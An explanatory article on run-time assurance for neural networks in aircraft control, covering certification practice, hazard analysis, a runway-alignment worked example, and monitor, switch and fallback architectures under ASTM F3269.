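# Run-time safety monitors for neural networks in flight control

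## Neural networks in flight control and why they are watched in flight

A run-time monitor checks a system while it operates, and raises an alarm or triggers a response when the system violates a condition. Engineers want such monitors for neural networks in flight control because a network learns its behaviour from examples, whereas aviation developed its assurance methods for behaviour that a programmer wrote down.

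A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers (the weights), adds the products and a constant, and passes on the sum, often replacing a negative sum with zero. Training adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs fit the training examples. Developers normally freeze the weights before flight, although a few research aircraft have carried networks that kept adapting in the air.

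### The flight-control loop

Flight control works as a loop. Sensors measure airspeed, altitude, position, orientation and other quantities, and software combines these measurements into an estimate of the aircraft's state. A controller compares the estimate with the target set by the pilot or autopilot and computes a command. Actuators then move the control surfaces (elevators, ailerons and rudder). The sensors measure how the aircraft responds, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

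A neural network can replace the controller in this loop and compute the commands, or it can estimate something that the controller needs.

Networks that compute commands often come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that this method has produced highly effective controllers for complex systems, but that relying on them may lead to unstable behaviour and crashes. Errors can compound because each command changes the aircraft's state, and with it the network's next input. A slightly wrong command can put the aircraft in an attitude that was rare in training, where the next command may be worse.

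Vision-based landing guidance is an example of estimation. A network estimates the runway's position from camera images, and a conventional controller or a pilot steers by that estimate. Cruceru, van Dijk and colleagues at the Swiss company Daedalean spent a year on such a system in research that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored. Verifying the controller does not remove the danger, because if the network places the centreline fifteen metres too far to the left, even a perfect controller will fly the aircraft fifteen metres off course.

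Some such errors are certain to occur. The National Academies attribute them to gaps in the training data, human labelling mistakes, and the tendency of learning methods to favour common cases over rare ones. Networks also pick up accidental cues. One system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

### Where such networks fly today

Very little of the AI now used in aircraft moves control surfaces, and the clearest cases are experimental or military. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* (2026) describes a reporter's flight in a Cessna Caravan, labeled "experimental", that the start-up Merlin Labs had equipped to fly itself. The system turned to a new course and landed in a slight crosswind while a test pilot in the left seat kept his hands off the controls. Merlin says it has completed hundreds of test flights on the way to FAA certification, and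 it holds a US Air Force contract worth more than $100 million to bring the system to C-130 cargo aircraft. The article mentions a model that processes spoken language from air traffic control but does not specify whether a neural network computes the control commands.

Military test flights went further some time ago. Abend, a retired airline captain who writes a column for *Flying*, recounts a mock dogfight between a human-flown F-16 and VISTA, an F-16 test bed with an AI platform. Frank Kendall, then US Air Force Secretary, rode in VISTA, and neither he nor the test pilot behind him touched the controls. More recently, the French manufacturer Dassault Aviation announced in September 2026 that it had flown two new AI algorithms on its Rafale fighter, as Guillot (2026) reported in *Dassault Aviation a testé deux IA souveraines à bord du Rafale*. AirPro News' *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests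 Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter* (2026) describes them as cockpit algorithms intended for the F5 version of the aircraft, due in the 2030s. A cockpit algorithm may inform the crew without controlling the aircraft, so the Rafale flights are weak evidence for networks inside a fighter's control loop.

Civil aviation is more cautious. Commercial operators use machine learning to plan routes, predict maintenance needs and inspect airframes, but not to make flight-critical decisions, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation*. Fliegerfaust's *AI in commercial aviation* reports that in 2025 aircraft manufacturers were testing computer vision for diversion, landing and taxiing, always with the crew involved.

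Daedalean's PilotEye, which uses a neural network to search camera images for other aircraft and warns the pilot, was the product that came closest to civil approval in 2025. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, reported that the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, had completed two of four audits and that Daedalean expected a certificate by the end of that year. In the second half of 2025, *Daedalean PilotEye*, by the pilots' association AOPA, still found no safety-critical AI certified for civil use. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager later said the agency might certify an AI traffic-detection system early in 2026. When the defence company Destinus (2026) completed its purchase of Daedalean that January, its press release called Daedalean's technology "certified" without naming a certificate, which is weak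 evidence that an authority had granted one. Even a granted certificate would cover only a system that points out traffic to a human pilot, so it would provide little evidence about networks that control the aircraft.

### How aviation normally assures software

The process begins with engineers listing the ways each function of an aircraft system can fail and classifying each failure by its effect, from catastrophic to no safety effect. The classification determines the failure's maximum allowed probability per flight hour and the design assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E that sets how rigorously the developer must work.

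*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reports such an assessment of a small system that uses neural networks to recognise which lights are connected to an aircraft computer. The failures assessed span the whole scale.

| Level | Worst effect of failure | Failure of that severity in the lighting system |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | The system drives a device that is not a light, with a risk of fire |
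| B | Hazardous | Emergency lighting fails entirely |
| C | Major | The system takes a broken light for a working one |
| D | Minor | The system takes a working light for a broken one, so maintenance comes early |
| E | No safety effect | A light shows the wrong colour |

The assurance level (DAL) depends on a function and the consequences of its failure, not on the algorithm. Luettig and colleagues place emergency lighting at DAL A and cabin lighting at DAL D, though both could use the same recognition method. PilotEye's developer aimed for DAL C. A network that commanded an airliner's control surfaces with nothing to check it would be at DAL A, because it could bring the aircraft down.

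For software, the level determines how much evidence the developer must provide under DO-178C, the guidance document for airborne software. The developer refines what the system must do into high-level requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. At DAL D the evidence may stop at the high-level requirements, but from DAL C upwards it must cover all levels. Traceability links each requirement to particular code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement.

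Tests derived from the requirements show that the software does what it should. Structural coverage then measures how much of the code those tests exercised. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, an incomplete requirement or a behaviour nobody intended. The most critical software needs modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must make every decision in the code take each possible outcome and show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, three tests are enough for the rule "if the airspeed is low and the aircraft is airborne, lower the nose": one with both conditions true, one with only the airspeed low, and one with only the aircraft airborne.

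### Why these methods say little about trained weights

Consider a made-up network with three neurons that lines an aircraft up with a runway. Its input *d* is the distance in metres to the right of the centreline, negative if the aircraft is to the left. Its output is a bank angle in degrees, positive for a bank to the right. The requirement is simple: bank towards the centreline. Suppose that training produced this function:

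bank = −0.2 × max(0, *d*) + 0.2 × max(0, −*d*) + 0.32 × max(0, *d* − 30)

An engineer tests the program at three distances and gets the right direction each time. The last column shows the same program with one weight changed from 0.32 to zero.

| Distance *d* | Bank, weight 0.32 | Bank, weight 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 m (tested) | 2° right | 2° right |
| 10 m (tested) | 2° left | 2° left |
| 40 m (tested) | 4.8° left | 8° left |
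| 100 m (not tested) | **2.4° right** | 20° left |

The three tests achieve complete coverage because they run every line of the program, switch every neuron on and off, and take both branches of every "max". Yet beyond 80 metres the trained network banks the aircraft away from the runway, while the altered network behaves correctly. The two programs have identical code, so any measure of the code gives the same result for both.

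In conventional software, a reviewer might have caught this, because a programmer who wrote a special case for distances above 30 metres would have had to trace it to a requirement. Here, both the 30 and the 0.32 came from training, and neither appears in any requirement.

A fourth test at 100 metres would expose the fault, and with one input and three neurons anyone could find it by hand. This is not practical for a network that takes a camera image as input and has millions of weights. Goodloe, of NASA, argues in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that test coverage in which every neuron is activated is neither difficult to achieve nor very meaningful.

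The program that does a neural network's multiplications and additions is ordinary code, and DO-178C applies to it well enough, but the weights it reads cannot be checked against requirements in the same way. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, therefore slightly overstated the problem when he told AOPA that AI software has "no lines of code that can be checked to meet requirements". Gouverneur is right that PilotEye always gives the same output for the same input, but so does the three-neuron network above, which is always wrong at 100 metres. Freezing a network's weights makes its output repeatable, but does not show what it will do with an image that nobody has tried.

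Mathematical proof is the obvious alternative to testing. Tools can show that a network's output has a given property for every input within stated bounds. Goodloe reports that they work very well on small examples but do not yet scale. They also need a property to prove, and nobody knows how to write one down for perception. Goodloe asks what a specification of a hummingbird would look like, and a runway seen by a camera at dusk presents the same difficulty. As Luettig and colleagues put it, the training data in practice stand in for the low-level requirements, and a gap remains between what the developer specified and what the network does.

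A developer may meet a statistical requirement on the test data, such as recognising an object 98 per cent of the time, but the safety case must still cover the other 2 per cent and data unlike any in the test set. Luettig and colleagues see two ways to limit the harm from poor performance on unseen data: ensure that such situations are very improbable, or add a run-time monitor. They say that calculating how reliable a learned function will be per flight hour is still an open research question. This makes the first approach hard to demonstrate and is the main reason for the interest in monitors.

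### What a monitor adds

With a monitor, part of the safety check takes place during flight. The developer has to show that a trusted part of the system will detect an unsafe act (here, an output or command that would endanger the aircraft if carried out) and respond in time, rather than show in advance that the network never produces one. Run-time assurance (RTA) is the architecture based on this idea. It uses a trusted monitor and a trusted fallback, a simpler function that takes over when the monitor triggers, to keep the aircraft safe even though one function in it is not fully verified.

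Monitoring only partly avoids the specification problem, because a monitor also needs a condition to check. Goodloe contrasts a learned autopilot that must stay inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on the map, with a classifier that must recognise a Persian cat. Software can continuously compare the aircraft's position with the boundary, but it has no comparable way to confirm that an image shows a Persian cat. Networks that compute commands are therefore easier to monitor, because engineers can write down the physical limits on the aircraft's motion. A monitor for a network that estimates the runway's position must rely on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unfamiliar image or a disagreement with another sensor.

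Any such check can fail in two ways. A false alarm occurs when the monitor triggers although the network is behaving acceptably. On a landing approach, this might interrupt a good descent and force a go-around. A missed detection occurs when the monitor lets a dangerous condition or output through, leaving the aircraft as exposed as if it had no monitor. Luettig and colleagues doubt that good monitors for learned functions are easy to develop. They note that a network's own confidence values can be unreliable on unseen data, and that the complexity of what it computes makes a dissimilar backup hard to build.

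Monitoring is also only one of several defences. For example, low sun might dazzle the camera on an approach and cause the network to misplace the runway. Prevention happens months earlier, in design, when the developer collects more images with the sun low and retrains the network. Preemption happens during the approach and is the monitor's job. The glare is a substandard condition, meaning a state of the data, the network or the surroundings that makes an unsafe act more likely but has not yet caused one. The monitor acts on it before the controller banks the aircraft towards the wrong place. Recovery happens after the aircraft has strayed, when the crew or an automatic system must bring it back with the remaining height and time.

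## Working back from an unsafe act to the conditions a monitor can catch

Anyone can guess that low sun will interfere with a camera, but designers also need to find the less obvious conditions. They usually start from the accident and work backwards, asking at each step what made that event possible.

### The accident model

The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as a row of Swiss cheese slices. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up and let a hazard through. Scott Shappell and Doug Wiegmann drew heavily on this picture when they developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which the US Navy originally used to investigate human error in aviation, according to SKYbrary's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2024).

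Wiegmann and Shappell's *A Human Error Approach to Aviation Accident Analysis* describes four layers of causes: unsafe acts, their preconditions, unsafe supervision and organisational factors. Suppose a tired pilot taxiing at dusk misjudges the distance to a parked aircraft and clips its wing. The misjudgement is the unsafe act, and fatigue and poor light are its preconditions. A supervisor's decision to schedule the flight after too little rest is unsafe supervision, and the pilot shortage that led to that decision is an organisational factor.

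The US Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) describes unsafe acts as active failures. Latent failures are hazardous conditions elsewhere in the organisation, which may lie dormant for years. The department tells its investigators that every unsafe act has at least one precondition. If the same were true of neural networks and instruments could detect every precondition, a monitor could catch every dangerous output early.

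A substandard condition is the machine counterpart of a precondition. This mapping is an analogy, since no published work appears to apply HFACS to neural networks in flight control. HFACS divides unsafe acts into errors and known deviations, in which a person deliberately breaks a rule. The analogy fails for known deviations because a network that estimates a runway's position has no rules to break deliberately.

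In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA lists "Avoid Personification" as a guiding principle and asks engineers to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer. The agency says that human-centred language blurs who is responsible for safe operation, and that automation malfunctions differently from a person even when it does the same job.

The analogy with human error is a safer guide to where a monitor belongs than to why a network errs. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) presents run-time assurance as an architecture around a black box, which could be a human controller or a trained network. In both cases, the monitor checks the black box's output. HFACS therefore suggests starting with the dangerous output, then examining the conditions just before it, and then the decisions made long before the flight.

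### From training data to unsafe act

Dependability theory, the study of how computer systems fail, has a causal chain that fits machines more directly. In the version by Avizienis and colleagues, a fault puts a system into an erroneous state, and the error becomes a failure when the system no longer meets its objectives. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adapts this chain to trained models.

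In Burton's model, limitations in a neural network's training data or architecture leave the network with an insufficiency, such as poor performance on certain images. The insufficiency does no harm until an input with particular features, called a triggering condition, exposes it and the network produces an erroneous output. Other software may compensate by suppressing outputs for unfamiliar inputs, repeating the calculation in another way or checking whether the result is plausible. A safety-related failure occurs only when this software does not compensate enough to prevent an unsafe action.

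The table shows one error at each stage of the chain. The HFACS column uses the analogy described above, and the warning times are rough estimates for this example.

| Link | Example | Nearest HFACS layer | Warning before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The developer collected few images with low sun | Organisational factors, supervision | Months |
| Insufficiency | The trained network misplaces the centreline in glare | Latent failure | Months, if testing reveals it |
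| Triggering condition | Low sun shines into the lens during a landing | Precondition | Seconds to minutes |
| Erroneous output | The network places the centreline 15 metres too far left | Unsafe act | Seconds |
| Unsafe movement | The aircraft heads for the runway's edge | Result of the unsafe act | Seconds or less |

Developers deal with the first two links before flight, and a run-time monitor can act at the other three. A monitor that acts later has better evidence but less time left. Glare means the estimate might be wrong, a disagreement with another sensor suggests that something is wrong, and a path towards the edge is dangerous whatever caused it.

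Where possible, a monitor should respond to the triggering condition, before the unsafe act occurs. Aviation already does something similar across whole fleets. According to the FAA, the industry analyses data from real flights to find precursor events and reduce the risk before an accident occurs. Analysts can spend weeks on that work, but a monitor has only the time left in the flight.

### From a hazardous output to an observable sign

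The backward search begins with a list of hazardous outputs. Hobbs and six co-authors (2022) made one for a neural network that flies an unmanned wingman in formation with a crewed aircraft. They started from accidents, hazards and the safety constraints that would prevent them, and drew a diagram of who and what controls the aircraft. They then applied Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines the interactions in the diagram for unsafe control actions. The list has to state the circumstances as well as the command because a turn towards the lead aircraft, for example, is harmless at a wide spacing but unsafe at a narrow one.

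The next step is to find what could cause each output. The causes include more than the ways the network could be wrong, as Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) show in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*. They separate three boundaries on an output: how close to the true value it must be to count as accurate, how much error the requirement allows, and how much error the surrounding system can safely tolerate.

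These boundaries may not match. Suppose an estimate of an aircraft's sideways position counts as accurate within 1 metre, and the requirement allows an error of 3 metres. An error of 4 metres in the middle of a wide runway violates the requirement but may harm nobody. An error of 0.8 metres counts as accurate but could still cause a collision if the aircraft is passing a parked vehicle with half a metre to spare.

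Smith and colleagues define a "hazard contribution mode" as a way that a learned component's output can lead to a hazardous state. They distinguish four modes by whether the output is accurate and whether the behaviour resembles what developers anticipated and saw during validation.

- **Expected and accurate.** A lane-keeping network measures the distance to a lane marking correctly, but roadworks have made that marking obsolete.
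- **Expected with error.** Sensor errors that the developers did not allow for make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is.
- **Unexpected and accurate.** A collision-avoidance network banks left, the best action according to its training. The rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right, so the two may collide.
- **Unexpected with error.** The output is wrong in a way that validation did not reveal, for example because operating conditions have shifted away from the training data.

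Smith and colleagues argue that developers may be able to manage the expected modes largely by prevention, but will likely have to rely more on run-time detection and recovery for the unexpected ones. For the accurate modes, checking the network alone is not enough. A perfect detector of wrong answers would accept both the distance to the obsolete marking and the left bank, because neither is wrong by the network's own standard. To catch them, a monitor must check the consequences, such as the predicted distance to the other aircraft.

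The designer then needs a measurable sign of each cause. *Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) proposes looking for these signs over three periods. Present-time monitoring checks the current input, internal state or output against limits. Near-past monitoring examines a window of recent cycles, and near-future monitoring extends the current trend to predict whether it will cross a limit.

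Each period can reveal a problem that the others miss. For example, a network might estimate that an aircraft is 4 metres right of the centreline and, a tenth of a second later, 3 metres left of it. Both positions are on the runway, so a check of only the present estimate would pass each one, but no aircraft moves 7 metres sideways in a tenth of a second. If the estimates instead moved steadily towards the edge, each one would look reasonable, but a monitor could detect the problem from the trend.

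The recent past also matters because single errors and persistent errors have different effects. Kaakai and Raffi assume that engineers have designed the wider system so that no single failure causes a disaster. One wrong prediction is then tolerable, but a run of them leaves the system exposed to a second failure. A network that is right 99 per cent of the time and runs ten times a second will make an error every ten seconds on average. These errors are likely to come in runs, because consecutive camera images are nearly identical and a network that gets one wrong is likely to get the next ones wrong too. If the errors were independent, the chance that any particular ten predictions in a row were all wrong would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion.

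The evidence for combining the three periods is thin. Kaakai and Raffi tested only present-time checks, for brightness and blur, on images of car-part welds. An independent laboratory found that these checks caught at least 90 per cent of the degraded images but raised many false alarms. The near-past and near-future checks were still in development.

Aviation researchers have separately studied how to predict violations. Ancel and colleagues (2022) describe onboard automation for NASA that runs independently of the autopilot, predicts when the aircraft will violate a constraint and changes the autopilot's mode if necessary. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) addresses test pilots who perform aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose dynamics are only partly known. An alert must come early enough for the pilot to abort, so the software must work out whether the present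 state could lead to a violation. This makes even a clear limit, such as one on sideways acceleration, hard to monitor.

The last step is to estimate the time from sign to harm. A sign is useful only if

time from sign to harm > time to detect + time to confirm + time to respond.

Confirmation means waiting for further cycles to rule out a momentary disturbance. AVSI's *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020) concluded that an architecture with a monitor and a fallback could keep a learned system adequately safe, provided it could detect and intercept out-of-bounds behaviour within acceptable delays. AVSI is an aerospace research group, and the project's members included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA.

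### A worked example: aligning an aircraft with the runway

The procedure can be tried on a hypothetical system that Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) devised in a research report for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. The system keeps an aircraft's nose aligned with the runway's centreline after touchdown. The report mainly develops a safety argument for such systems, but it also includes the design and a hazard assessment.

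The system has three cameras, on the nose, the left wing and the right wing. Each feeds its own runway perception subsystem, which contains an input filter and a trained neural network. The filter blocks images that differ too much from the training data. The network uses each image that passes to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the centreline. The flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. Paul and colleagues consider one version in which a human can override the autopilot and another with no human supervision.

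The network is tiny and comes from earlier research, which used images of a simulated Cessna Caravan on a simulated runway. Software crops each image, converts it to greyscale and shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels before the network receives it.

The hazard assessment examined two ways each function can fail. It can stop, or it can give wrong results that nobody detects. Paul and colleagues stress that their list of failure conditions is not exhaustive.

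| Level | Failure condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of lateral steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| Perception subsystems together | Loss of correction data from all three | The flight management system may fail to determine the aircraft's alignment |
| Perception subsystems together | Hazardously misleading correction data | The flight management system may determine a wrong path |
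| Neural network | Robustness failure, caused by noise or distortion absent from the training data | The network gives incorrect estimates |
| Neural network | Out-of-distribution input, for example after a change of sensor or calibration | The filter blocks the image and the network gives no estimate |

Paul and colleagues rate the four upper conditions as catastrophic, which makes the last row a problem. Blocking an unfamiliar image prevents a misleading estimate but also removes an estimate that the aircraft may need. If the same condition affects all three cameras, three correctly working filters can together cause a catastrophic loss of data. Detecting a substandard condition is therefore useful only if something else can then steer the aircraft.

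Night is the clearest substandard condition in the data. The network trained on images from all lighting conditions had an average squared error of 15.7 on night images, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 on morning, afternoon and overcast images. A network trained only on morning images had an error of 103 at night. These figures combine errors in distance and angle, so they cannot be converted to metres, but they show that a designer should treat darkness as a warning.

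One step in preparing images for the network shifts the pixel values so that every image has the same average brightness. A monitor that received only the prepared image could not use average brightness to recognise night, so it would need the original image, a light sensor or a clock.

The hardest case is a wrong estimate from an ordinary-looking image. Paul and colleagues point out that a single perception subsystem cannot catch such an error because it has no information beyond its training data with which to judge the estimate. They therefore use three subsystems and require the flight management system to announce a failure when the three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

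The requirement doesn't specify the length of a cycle or the size of a disagreement, and the rule's usefulness depends on the cycle length. Suppose an aircraft is rolling at 30 metres per second and wrong estimates have turned it 3 degrees away from the centreline. It moves sideways at 30 × sin 3°, or about 1.6 metres per second, and reaches the edge of a 30-metre-wide runway from the middle in roughly 9.5 seconds. At ten cycles a second, the rule takes one second, which leaves 8.5 seconds for the response. At one cycle a second, it takes ten seconds, so the aircraft leaves the runway before the announcement.

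An announcement is also only part of a response. A pilot who hears it can take over, but in the version without human supervision, the announcement has no effect unless another function starts to steer.

The next table applies the whole procedure to this system. The responses are suggestions, not part of the published design. The times assume the made-up landing above and ten cycles a second.

| Condition | Observable sign | Warning time | Response |
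|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Clock, light sensor or original image | Minutes, before the approach | Leave the system off and use another means of steering |
| Dirt on one lens | One filter repeatedly blocks images | Minutes if it appears on approach, seconds after touchdown | Steer by the other two cameras |
| Fog that affects all cameras | All three filters block images | Minutes on approach, seconds after touchdown | Go around if still airborne; otherwise the fallback or pilot steers |
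| One network wrong on an ordinary image | Its estimates differ from the other two | No immediate harm if the other two are right | Ignore that network |
| All three networks disagree | Ten cycles of disagreement | About 8.5 seconds | Announce the failure and switch to the fallback or pilot |
| All three networks wrong in the same way | Disagreement with an independent position source | About 8.5 seconds after ten cycles; none without such a source | The fallback steers by the independent source |
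| Aircraft drifting towards the edge | Predicted path crosses the edge, using independent position data | As far ahead as the prediction is reliable, at most 9.5 seconds | The fallback steers back and brakes |

### Errors without warning, and warnings without error

The table shows two cases where preemption is weak. One is an ordinary image that produces a wrong estimate. In Burton's chain, the cause of this error is a gap in the training data, and the triggering condition is some feature of the image. But the gap cannot be observed in flight, and nobody may know which feature matters, so the first sign of the error is the network's output. The Department of Defense's rule that every unsafe act has a precondition could therefore hold for networks without helping a monitor, which needs a precondition it can measure.

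Comparing three networks helps only when they make different errors. If all three learned from similar data, the same unusual runway marking may mislead them in the same way, and their agreement will then wrongly appear to confirm the result. Kaakai and Raffi address this danger with the design principle that a monitor should not share a cause of failure with the function it monitors. A radio signal or satellite position is therefore a better check on three cameras than a fourth camera.

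The opposite problem is a substandard condition that leads to no error. Harris and Li (2017), in *Using neural networks to predict HFACS unsafe acts from the pre-conditions*, examined the link between preconditions and unsafe acts in 523 military aircraft accidents. HFACS assumes that one precondition can lead to many different unsafe acts. Their network classified about 74 per cent of the unsafe acts correctly from the preconditions. This shows a connection between the two, but it is weak evidence that preconditions predict accidents, because the data covered only accidents and cannot show, for example, how many tired pilots landed safely.

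The same gap affects monitors. Suppose glare causes a dangerous estimate on one in twenty of the landings where it occurs. A monitor that ordered a go-around whenever it detected glare would interrupt twenty landings, on average, to prevent one dangerous estimate. The other nineteen would be false alarms, even though the glare was real. Go-arounds also carry risks of their own.

The response should therefore depend on the strength of the warning sign and the time available. Glare alone might justify a minor, reversible step, such as relying more on another sensor or warning the crew. Glare combined with disagreement between sensors could justify a go-around. A predicted path off the runway justifies an immediate switch to the fallback, since waiting for better evidence would use up the time needed to steer back.

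The system also needs a final check on the commands or the aircraft's path, because some errors have no measurable precursor for earlier checks to catch. This check must work without recognising the cause of the error. The hardest requirement on the fallback is to succeed in the time left after this check, even when the first warning comes from the aircraft's own movement.

Some hazards will have no warning sign early enough to act on. A monitor cannot cover these, so the designer has to change the system or how it is used. For runway alignment, that could mean limiting the system to daylight, adding an independent position sensor or requiring a pilot who is ready to steer.

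## Arranging the network, the monitor and the fallback

A monitor prevents an accident only if its alarm changes what the aircraft does. The designer must therefore decide how the network, the monitor and the fallback connect, which data each may use, and which of them controls the aircraft at any moment.

### From Simplex to a published standard

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the usual arrangement to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 for upgrading control systems safely while they run. Lui Sha, who used it in an aerospace context in 2001, described it as using simplicity to control complexity. A complicated, high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a simple controller backed by strong evidence protects it.

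In 2013, Clark and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory called the idea run-time assurance (RTA). Two years later, Schierman and colleagues extended it to systems with several fallbacks, and to tasks ranging from controlling one aircraft's motion to planning missions for a fleet.

ASTM, a standards organisation, published the first edition of F3269 in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for unmanned aircraft but may also apply to parts of crewed ones. It uses the term "complex function" for anything that has not gone through accepted design assurance. This includes neural networks and car parts whose source code the aircraft's developer cannot obtain.

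### What each component receives and emits

The standard surrounds the complex function with four components that must be assured, meaning that sufficient evidence shows their developer worked with acceptable rigour.

| Component | Receives | Emits | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Sensor and other data, trusted or not; also the network's output if the monitor checks it directly | Checked data, with their accuracy, precision, update rate and delay | Yes |
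| Complex function (the network) | Any data, including untrusted data | A command or an estimate | No |
| Safety monitor | Checked data from the input manager | The choice of one source | Yes |
| Switch | The monitor's choice and the outputs of the network and fallback | The chosen output | Yes |
| Recovery function (the fallback) | Checked data from the input manager | An alternative command or estimate | Yes |

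Suppose a network flies an unmanned aircraft at 50 metres per second inside a geofence, and the system runs ten cycles a second. In each cycle, the input manager first conditions the data, for example by rejecting a heading of 400 degrees or a value that is not a number. It then checks whether the measurements fit a known model of how the aircraft behaves. If the satellite position has jumped 60 metres since the last cycle, the position must be wrong, because the aircraft can have travelled only about 5 metres.

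Meanwhile, the network computes a bank command and sends it to the switch. The monitor compares the checked position and velocity with the trigger threshold. While the aircraft is within the threshold, the monitor selects the network, and the switch passes on the network's command. Beyond the threshold, the monitor selects the fallback, which turns the aircraft away from the boundary. The switch accepts a selection only from the monitor and must always have exactly one source, so exactly one controller commands the ailerons in each cycle.

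The monitor may check the network's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both. In the draft that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the network's output went directly to the monitor, and the working group was still debating whether to send it through the input manager first. The published standard requires this step. The input manager protects the monitor from malformed data, but only the monitor can catch a well-formed command that is wrong, such as one to bank towards the geofence.

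The space between the trigger threshold and the safety limit is called the recovery region. An aircraft that enters it may return to normal operation under the network or remain there safely under the fallback. If the aircraft crosses the safety limit, the RTA system has failed by definition, even if no harm follows.

### Declaring an output invalid, switching and filtering

Designers can connect a monitor in other ways. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines arrangements that aviation has long used, and what happens when the complicated part is a neural network.

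The simplest option is to put a monitor beside the network to disconnect its output or mark it as invalid. Fenn and colleagues point out that this assumes losing the function matters less than getting a wrong result. That may be true of landing guidance on a clear day, when the pilot can look out of the window, but not of the runway alignment system in the previous section, where losing all three estimates was itself catastrophic.

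Another option is a backup without a separate monitor, so the main function has to detect its own failure, stop and alert the backup. This works best when a failed component goes silent, but a network that places the runway 15 metres too far left still sends a number in the usual format. Fenn and colleagues know of little evidence that learned functions can diagnose such errors themselves.

The switching arrangement in F3269 combines a monitor with a backup. It protects against loss of the function, and against wrong results if the monitor can recognise them.

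A filter modifies the network's command to keep it safe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) uses one for the unmanned wingman described earlier. Suppose the network commands a bank of 30 degrees towards the lead aircraft, but anything over 18 degrees would bring the two too close together. The filter sends 18 degrees, the safe command closest to the original. A switch would discard the command and start a planned manoeuvre, such as a turn away. Hobbs and colleagues favour the filter because it intervenes more smoothly and interferes less with the mission.

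A filter works only if the network's command reaches it in time, it has an accurate model of the aircraft's response, and at least one safe command still exists. If the wingman is already at the minimum distance and closing fast, no command can prevent a violation, so the filter has to act earlier.

Filtering also leaves a faulty network partly in control. A network that keeps steering towards the lead aircraft will hold the wingman at the edge of the permitted space for as long as the fault lasts. A latched design avoids this by giving control to the trusted source until the aircraft meets specified conditions. The drawback is that a false alarm interrupts the network for longer.

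Engineers can alter estimates as well as commands. One method developed for cars enlarges the box that a network draws around an object in an image, so that the box is certain to contain the whole object. Fenn and colleagues object that this doesn't help when the network misses an object completely, such as another aircraft, because there is no box to enlarge.

A second method replaces the network's estimate with a safe worst-case value when the reported uncertainty is high. This method can miss errors, because a network can be wrong even when its reported uncertainty is low. Some versions also accept more uncertainty when the situation appears less risky. Fenn and colleagues consider this unlikely to be acceptable for critical aircraft functions, because it reduces aviation's margin for unforeseen conditions.

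### Dividing the assurance levels

The arrangement determines how much evidence each part needs. Nagarajan and colleagues state that the trusted components must have the same assurance level as the function they protect, so if a network performs a DAL A function, its monitor, switch and fallback must all be at DAL A. Fenn and colleagues describe how, under current practice, the complex function, here the network, could then be assigned a lower level.

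| Arrangement for a DAL A job | Complex function | Monitor | Fallback or backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex function alone | A | None | None |
| Monitor that declares outputs invalid | C | A | None |
| Backup without a separate monitor | C | None | A |
| Monitor and backup | C | A | A |

This division is attractive because a monitor that compares a position with a boundary is much easier to verify than a network with millions of weights. But Fenn and colleagues give three conditions for applying it to a learned function:

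- The network must still reach at least DAL C, and designers may take credit for the reduction only once. If they have already lowered the network's level because of a backup elsewhere in the aircraft, they cannot lower it again because of the monitor.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the network under all operating conditions.
- No failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail.

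Fenn and colleagues think engineers could meet the last condition by isolating the monitor from the network, but doubt whether the other two are achievable. Even DAL C software needs low-level requirements, which trained weights lack. A monitor therefore reduces the assurance problem without removing it, at least under the rules Fenn and colleagues apply.

Detecting every failure is just as hard. A monitor that detects unfamiliar images is often a learned function itself, so it brings back the problem it was meant to solve. It is difficult even to specify a monitor for images that look familiar but will mislead the network. Fenn and colleagues also question the usual assumption that a monitor costs much less to develop than the function it checks.

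### Shared sensors and shared assumptions

The division of levels also depends on whether the network and the monitor fail independently. Suppose a network produces a dangerous output once in 1,000 flight hours, and its monitor misses one in 10,000 of these outputs. If the two fail independently, a dangerous output gets through once in 10 million hours. But if one in 100 of the dangerous outputs comes from a sensor fault that also misleads the monitor, those alone get through once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often. Improving the monitor's algorithm will not catch these outputs, because it is working from bad data.

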